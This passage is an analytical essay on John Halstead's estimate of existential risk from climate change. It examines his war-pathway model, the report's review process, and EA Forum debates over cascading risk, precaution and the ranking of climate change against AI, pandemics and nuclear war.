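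"Top-down" studies instead estimate how output has responded to temperature in the past. In 2015 Marshall Burke and colleagues found that 4°C of warming would reduce output by about 23 percent, with a 5 percent chance of a 60 percent loss. Halstead thought these results depended too much on the choice of statistical model, and that the effects of a hot year were a poor guide to those of a permanently hotter climate. But even a 23 percent loss would leave average income in this example about three times as high as it is now.

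Later research has supported his distrust of the method but has not settled how large the damage would be. In 2024 Maximilian Kotz and colleagues published a much higher estimate in *Nature*. Critics then showed that removing Uzbekistan, whose data were anomalous, cut the projected loss in 2100 under high emissions from 62 to 23 percent. Kotz and his colleagues retracted the paper in December 2025. But in 2025 Timothy Neal and colleagues argued that earlier studies had ignored how heat elsewhere disrupts a country's trade. Including this effect raised their estimate of the loss at 4°C of warming from 11 to 40 percent.

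Models that stop in 2100 are an odd choice for a longtermist. *Climate Change & Longtermism* best answers this objection in its chapters on emissions. Halstead expected the world to decarbonise completely between 2050 and 2080, after which temperatures would stay roughly level for a century and then slowly fall. People after 2100 would therefore face little extra heat, and they would probably be richer. This is a reasonable answer for heat but not for the oceans, because Halstead also expected the seas to rise by 10 metres over 10,000 years, and the Atlantic circulation may fail after the period that most economic models cover.

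### From a failed harvest to a great-power war

Most of Halstead's 1 in 100,000 estimate comes from one sequence of events. Warming damages farming in South Asia, which causes civil conflict. The conflict makes war with a neighbouring power more likely, and the tension or fighting leads to an existential catastrophe, mainly through AI, engineered pathogens or an unforeseen technology.

Halstead assumed that all the risk came from conflict between India and Pakistan or between India and China. The report's text gives some of the inputs behind his pessimistic estimate of 1 in 1,000:

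| Input | Pessimistic value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change's share of the risk of civil conflict in India and Pakistan | One third | Disputed statistical studies |
| Civil conflict's share of the risk of war between them | 20% | Judgement, informed by studies of past conflicts |
| India–Pakistan share of the AI risk from great-power war | 10% | Judgement |
| India–Pakistan share of the biological risk from great-power war | 30% | Judgement |
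| India–Pakistan share of other technological risk from great-power war | 20% | Judgement |

The link between warming and civil conflict has the most evidence. A 2015 review by Burke and colleagues implies that 2°C of warming would raise the risk of civil conflict by about 50 percent. Climate change would then account for a third of the new total risk, which matches Halstead's pessimistic input. He thought the true effect was at most half as large, partly because most of the data came from Africa.

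There is also evidence that civil wars spread. Kristian Gleditsch and colleagues found in 2008 that a civil war raised the chance of a military dispute between two countries by 50 to 80 percent. These disputes include threats and shows of force, so the effect on actual war could be quite different. Halstead found little sign that recessions cause wars, and he expected most people displaced by the weather to stay in their own countries.

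He was also reassured that countries usually cooperate over water. Researchers found no formal war over water between 1948 and 2000, and the commission that India and Pakistan set up to manage the Indus had survived two wars between them. In April 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Kashmir, India suspended the treaty that created the commission, and the two countries fought for four days in May. The fighting did not start over water, which fits Halstead's view that other causes matter more, but the treaty is less reassuring now than it was in 2022.

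He was less careful about the economic route to war. He supposed that 4°C would cost 40 percent of output, multiplied this by a 5 percent chance and got an expected loss of 2 percent. This leaves out the other 95 percent of outcomes. In the models he preferred, India loses 4 to 8 percent with only 2.5°C of warming, so the expected loss must be well above 2 percent.

The remaining inputs are mostly guesses, but they show why Halstead found it hard to exceed 1 in 1,000. On the pessimistic values, climate change accounts for a third of 20 percent, or about 7 percent, of the risk of an India–Pakistan war. Ord's estimates were about 10 percent for AI and 3 percent for engineered pandemics, and he put unforeseen technologies at about 3 percent too. Suppose, implausibly, that all of this risk came from great-power war. The contribution of climate change through India and Pakistan would then be:

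(10% × 0.1 + 3% × 0.3 + 3% × 0.2) × 0.2 × ⅓ ≈ 0.17%, or 1 in 600

If war accounted for only a tenth of the risk from these technologies, the result would be 1 in 6,000. China would add something to both figures.

The best guess of 1 in 100,000 is more fragile. Halstead left a war between the United States and China out of the calculation because he could not see how climate change would do much to cause one. But he also thought that this war mattered most for the risk from AI. If such a war added 1 percentage point to existential risk this century, and climate change were responsible for one thousandth of that, this alone would come to 1 in 100,000, as much as his entire best guess.

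A best guess can also be much lower than the average of all the estimates a person considers possible. For example, someone who thought the pessimistic estimate had a 5 percent chance of being right, and otherwise accepted Halstead's best guess, should put the risk at about 6 in 100,000. Halstead warned that the model could give a false sense of precision. The calculation is much stronger evidence that the risk is small than it is for any particular number.

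### Who checked the report

Halstead named 19 expert reviewers, including Laura Jackson of the UK Met Office, the permafrost researcher Christina Schädel and James Ozden of the protest group Extinction Rebellion. Gibbins and Burgess, who took opposite sides in PNAS, were also reviewers. Most reviewers read only the sections on their own subjects, and none could stop Halstead from publishing. A later blog post, *Summary of John Halstead's Book-Length Report on Existential Risks From Climate Change*, described the report as vetted by 19 experts, which makes the process sound more like a journal's peer review than it was.

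A critic on the EA Forum asked whether anyone had reviewed the overall approach of *Climate Change & Longtermism*. Halstead replied that lots of people had looked at the whole report and had been free to point out anything he had missed. Another commenter was impressed by the reviewers but could not tell how Halstead had chosen them, and suggested paying for one to three months of dedicated criticism. In one of the forum's more detailed checks, a reader named Noah pointed out that Halstead's figure of 1 trillion tonnes of carbon in permafrost covered only the top three metres of soil, and that the usual total was about 1.5 trillion.

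Nobody there seems to have checked the war model as closely. Only one of the 19 reviewers, Cullen Hendrix of the University of Denver, appears to have specialised in armed conflict, although the headline figure depends more on the chapter on war than on any other.

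## August 2022 to 2026: cascading risk and the ranking of problems

Critics on the EA Forum mostly objected to Halstead's method. In the thread under *Climate Change & Longtermism*, Futerman wrote that Halstead had never mentioned systemic risk or cascading risk, in which one harmful impact triggers a chain of others. Futerman added that Halstead had left out vulnerability and exposure and had cited hardly any of the specialist literature on climate catastrophe. Skraeling asked whether Halstead could have given cascading risk a few of the report's 437 pages.

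Halstead replied that he had read the main papers and answered their arguments without naming the papers. He said that every possible harm from climate change is either direct or indirect, so if he had assessed both correctly, he had assessed the whole risk. Skraeling objected that one could sort phenomena just as completely by whether their names had an odd or even number of letters. Halstead accepted the comparison, saying that anyone who correctly assessed the viruses whose names had an odd number of letters and those whose names had an even number would have assessed the danger from viruses.

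His logic was sound, but a complete classification can still contain bad estimates. Suppose a famine and a pandemic each have a 10 percent chance of occurring in a given decade. The chance of both is 1 percent if they are independent, but 5 percent if a famine raises the chance of a pandemic to 50 percent. An assessor who wrongly assumed independence could classify each disaster correctly and still understate the chance of both by a factor of five.

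Skraeling also distrusted Halstead's reliance on the IPCC, on the grounds that it moderated its conclusions for political reasons. A climate scientist in the thread had seen no strong evidence that the IPCC systematically understated risks, but agreed that it said too little about unlikely, extreme outcomes. The discussion turned bitter. Skraeling accused Halstead of bad faith and got a warning from the moderators, and Halstead apologised for guessing at Skraeling's identity.

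### Futerman's scenario

Halstead kept asking for a concrete pathway that he had missed, and Futerman eventually described one. In this scenario, countries adapt to warming with sea defences and new farming methods, but these are fragile, and food production becomes concentrated in fewer regions. When a disaster hits one of those regions, governments divert money to it and neglect maintenance elsewhere, unrest spreads, and a mid-sized economy collapses almost completely. Then an engineered pandemic kills 1 percent of the world's population during a major drought. A war over water draws in the great powers. India's government fails to relieve a famine, faces a rebellion and falls. China, also short of water, cuts off the source of the Brahmaputra, and someone sets off a tactical nuclear weapon. Markets collapse, and nobody can afford to keep adapting.

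Futerman called the story flawed and incomplete, and he ended it before it reached collapse or extinction. Halstead does not appear to have replied to it, and another reader found his silence "rather worrying".

Part of the story was already in Halstead's report, where his war model also runs from failed harvests through civil conflict in India to a confrontation with a neighbour. Futerman added that the disasters might coincide, and that each might use up the money and attention needed to deal with the next. Leaving out these possibilities is a gap in Halstead's model, which follows one chain of events at a time.

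The story does not include a probability, however. If it has nine steps, and each has an even chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has a chance of about 1 in 500. Several steps have a much lower chance than even. Futerman answered that there are thousands of such scenarios. A thousand distinct scenarios with a chance of 1 in 10 million each would add up to 1 in 10,000, ten times Halstead's best guess. Nobody knows how many scenarios there are or how likely a typical one is, so neither Halstead nor Futerman could show whether the total is that large.

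### Recovery after a collapse

A reader named Karthik objected that economic models which stop in 2100 leave out most of the damage that should concern a longtermist. Halstead answered that if this is the most important century in history, warming's effects during the century will largely determine its long-term effects. Karthik replied that this does not follow if the century is important because of AI and engineered pandemics, and warming has little influence on them. This was a good reply because Halstead held views close to both premises.

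Another commenter offered Halstead a better defence. If the world economy keeps growing by 3 percent a year, it will produce about a quadrillion dollars' worth of goods and services in 2100, enough to pay for removing carbon from the air on a huge scale. But someone else pointed out that this assumes no other catastrophe comes first.

Halstead had acknowledged that survivors of a nuclear war or a pandemic would have to rebuild in a less hospitable climate. He did not think this would be a large barrier at plausible levels of warming, and when Futerman asked for evidence, he cited economic models in which 4°C of warming reduces output by about 5 percent. Those models describe a world with working markets, fertiliser factories and air conditioning, so they are of little use for predicting how survivors who had lost these things would fare.

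He made a better argument in a later exchange: people already live well at average annual temperatures from about 10°C in Britain to nearly 25°C in South Asia. Survivors would probably find somewhere to farm, but even a small effect on recovery could matter. If other disasters have a 10 percent chance of causing a global collapse, and warming raises the chance of never recovering by one percentage point, climate change would add 1 in 1,000 to existential risk. That is a hundred times Halstead's best guess of 1 in 100,000. To stay within his figure, warming could raise the chance of never recovering by at most a hundredth of a percentage point. These inputs are invented, but Halstead's war calculation leaves out warming's effect on recovery, and this may be the largest omission in his estimate.

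### The second exchange

In November 2022 Futerman posted a talk he had given in Rotterdam, in which he contrasted two ways of studying existential risk. The "simple" approach ranks hazards such as pandemics and nuclear war separately, and he gave Halstead's report as a good example. The "complex" approach looks for weaknesses in the systems that people depend on. Futerman wanted the field to use both.

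Ord commented that he preferred to start with a simple model and add complexity only to fix a glaring fault. He also put the chance that climate change would cause a deep collapse of civilisation at about 1 percent, though he expected eventual recovery in most such cases. Another commenter gave New Zealand as an example of what the complex approach can find. The country grows plenty of food but moves it by road, and it had closed its only oil refinery. A list of hazards would probably miss this weakness, which a government could do something about.

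When Halstead asked for a number, Futerman said that climate change might add from less than 0.01 to 2 percentage points to existential risk, but that he had little confidence in such figures. The low end of that range is compatible with Halstead's estimate.

Halstead objected that Futerman's reasoning proved too much. If climate change could bring down civilisation through a chain of small failures, so could antimicrobial resistance, badly priced water or the war on drugs, and adding up all these risks would make collapse almost certain. He also asked why bad weather had not set off such a collapse in 1980 or the 1920s, when the world was poorer and weather disasters killed more people. Futerman replied that the highly connected world economy was new, and that a collapse with a 5 percent chance per century might easily not have happened yet. At that rate, the chance of a collapse between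 1980 and 2022 would have been only about 2 percent, so its absence is very weak evidence against his view. Halstead's first objection is stronger, since anyone who counts the indirect effects of climate change must also count those of the problems it is compared with.

Futerman also thought that it should take more evidence to dismiss a possible contributor to extinction than to take one seriously. This is a reasonable rule for deciding what to study, but it is less useful for deciding what to fund, because so many dangers would pass it.

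### What Halstead's ranking claims

Halstead asked how someone should use spare time or money, given what everyone else was already doing. He called climate change one of the most important problems in the world and wanted governments and companies to spend more on it. But he thought AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war were larger and more neglected problems. He also thought someone who wanted to prevent a great-power war would do better to work directly on relations between the powers than on climate change.

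To show how neglected the other problems were, he asked readers to imagine that only a few hundred people thought climate change important, that philanthropists spent a few million dollars a year on it instead of $10 billion, and that society spent $1 million instead of $1 trillion. (The imagined figures don't quite fit together, since philanthropic spending is part of society's spending.) He wrote that things were at least this bad for the other global catastrophic risks.

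A commenter replied that this overstated the contrast, since governments had spent billions of dollars on biodefence, even if not always well, and a great deal on limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. Two funders with priorities like Halstead's, Open Philanthropy and the Future Fund, were also spending hundreds of millions a year on catastrophic risks. Halstead agreed and said he would amend the passage. Climate spending of $1 trillion is a million times $1 million, but only 2,000 times $500 million and 200 times $5 billion. The other problems were still more neglected than climate change, but by a much smaller margin. The margin widened a little that November, when the Future Fund closed after the collapse of its backer, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

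For the size of the other risks, Halstead relied on surveys and forecasts:

| Danger | Forecast that Halstead cited in 2022 |
|---|---|
| AI | Better than humans at all relevant tasks by about 2042; around a 4% chance of causing human extinction this century |
| Engineered pathogens | 7% chance of killing more than 10% of people by 2100; 0.7% chance of killing more than 95% |
| Nuclear war | 8% chance of a thermonuclear war by 2070 |

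The 2042 date came from the forecasting site Metaculus, and a reader pointed out that the Metaculus question did not cover "all relevant tasks". Halstead also cited a model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra in which 2040 was the most likely date for transformative AI. Neither date measures how dangerous the technology would be, and Halstead's ranking depends much more on the 4 percent figure.

Futerman asked why Halstead trusted forecasters about AI and pandemics but not about the climate. He said that superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of prediction, had given a 1 percent chance that humanity would go extinct by 2100 with climate change as a necessary but not sufficient cause. That is a thousand times Halstead's best guess and a quarter of his figure for AI. The two risks overlap, since an extinction could require both warming and a dangerous technology. But the case for putting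 AI first would rest mostly on neglectedness if these numbers were right. Halstead answered that he had studied the climate for six years and still struggled to see how it could be a major catastrophic risk, whereas half an hour's reading about gene synthesis was enough to see its danger.

### Expected value and precaution

Kemp's approach to deep uncertainty gives more weight to precaution. Futerman compared crossing an environmental limit to walking into a dark forest, which may be safe but is better avoided. Halstead thought the proposed limits were arbitrary and that people should use expected value even when they are very uncertain.

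The two rules can recommend different actions. Suppose that a government can afford to prepare for a pandemic or for a cascade of climate disasters, but not both, and that at most one of them will happen. All the inputs here are assumed:

| Preparation | Deaths in a pandemic (10% chance) | Deaths in a climate cascade (0.1% chance) | Expected deaths | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For a pandemic | 10 million | 100 million | 1.1 million | 100 million |
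| For a climate cascade | 40 million | 70 million | 4.1 million | 70 million |

Expected value favours preparing for the pandemic, because it saves about 3 million lives on average. Minimax favours preparing for the climate cascade, because the worst outcome of that choice is less bad. The usual complaint against minimax is that it would favour the same choice even if the chance of a cascade were one in a billion.

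Minimax favors preparing for climate change in this example only because the pandemic's worst case kills fewer people. If an engineered pandemic or a hostile AI could kill everyone, the worst case would be extinction whichever danger the government prepared for, and minimax would favor neither choice. Precaution can also be a reason against both options. Futerman, who was studying proposals to reflect sunlight back into space, noted that both using such a technology and refusing it could lead to disaster.

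Kemp also prefers to assess risks together, and this preference has clearer practical consequences. David Denkenberger, one of Halstead's reviewers, studies how to feed people after a nuclear war. He told another reader in the thread that many of these foods, such as seaweed, would also help if harvests failed in several major farming regions at once. Counting only the benefits after a nuclear war would therefore undervalue this work.

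### If the argument is wrong

An assumed 5 percent chance that Halstead's argument is unsound, and that the risk is really 1 in 1,000, is enough to multiply his best guess by about six:

0.95 × 1/100,000 + 0.05 × 1/1,000 ≈ 6 in 100,000

Five-sixths of this total comes from the cases in which Halstead is wrong, so refining his model would reduce the total only a little. Looking for mistakes in the model could reduce it much more.

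AI still ranks above climate change, because the 4 percent that Halstead cited for AI is more than 600 times the climate figure. For climate change to match AI, warming would have to cause an existential catastrophe in about 80 percent of the cases in which his argument fails. Estimates for AI could be badly wrong too, but if there were an even chance that the true risk was negligible, the 4 percent would fall to 2, which is still more than 300 times the climate figure. The order could change if someone gave much more weight to the effect on recovery, or accepted the superforecasters' 1 percent.

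### Later positions

In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in November 2022, Torres accused Halstead and 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation MacAskill co-founded, of painting "a rosy picture of the climate crisis". A rejoinder in the Bulletin's *Climate Change* (2022) quoted the sources Torres had cited. 80,000 Hours had written in its profile of the problem that climate change could destabilise society, push millions into poverty and worsen other existential threats. Halstead had also warned that many low- and middle-income countries had never seen lasting improvements in living standards, and that a significant fraction of them might end up worse off than today. Torres's charge fits what Halstead said about average incomes, but it is unfair to his view as a whole.

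*Longtermists are an existential risk* records that Torres also quoted Lenton, one of Kemp's co-authors, who called MacAskill's claim that most regions could still grow crops at 15°C of warming "complete nonsense". MacAskill's claim is close to Halstead's view. Lenton replied that even 3°C would create major problems for agriculture and for where people could live, which could be true even if MacAskill is right about crops.

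In January 2023 a group of effective altruists anonymously published "Doing EA Better", a critique of the movement that linked to the thread about Halstead's report. They wanted the movement to rely less on its own senior figures and more on outside experts and peer review. Skraeling had worried that students would learn from Halstead that climate change was unimportant and never hear of the researchers who disagreed. These complaints about how a community forms its opinions are reasonable, but they don't provide a better estimate of the risk.

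On a blog set up to criticise effective altruism, the philosopher David Thorstad cited Halstead's report as evidence that Ord had exaggerated the risk from climate change, and argued that longtermists exaggerate existential risks in general. One forum commenter complained that such a blog was reinforcing the movement's usual view of the climate. But Thorstad's argument also casts doubt on the rest of the ranking. The climate is much better understood than AI or engineered pandemics, and Ord's figure for it was a hundred times Halstead's. If closer study cut Ord's 1 in 10 for AI by the same factor, it would fall to 1 in 1,000. That would still be higher than Halstead's figure for the climate, but the case for treating AI as an emergency would be weaker.

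Ord moved towards Halstead's view. In 2024 he said that the existential risk from climate change had fallen since he wrote *The Precipice*, because the highest emissions pathways had become less likely and scientists had narrowed the range for climate sensitivity. Halstead does not seem to have published a revised estimate. When forum members debated his report again in 2025, one critic thought that it summarised the research poorly and told people to read the IPCC reports instead. Those reports are a good way to learn about the climate, but they do not estimate the chance of human extinction.

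Kemp turned to the history of collapse in *Goliath's Curse* (2025), arguing that unequal societies ruled by domination become fragile and break under shocks, including changes in the climate. Wismayer (2025), in *Humanity's Endgame*, described the book as a warning that global society is "edging toward the precipice". Obermeier's interview with Kemp for the German newspaper *taz*, *Historiker Luke Kemp über Zivilisationen* (2026), was mainly about inequality, quiet collapses and psychopaths in power. The reviewer in Resilience's *Remember David* (2026) spent more time on disagreements with the book than on what it got right.

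Kemp still thought warming very dangerous. When the book came out, he said that the climatic shifts behind past collapses had usually involved about 1°C in one region, whereas the world now faced 3°C everywhere. Halstead had answered this kind of argument three years earlier, telling Futerman that most of those shifts were towards cold, that the collapses were local, and that they struck societies in which nine people in ten worked on the land. Rich countries now have far more food to spare and can import what they lack. This answer is strong for a drought in one region but weaker if several exporters lose their harvests in the same year.
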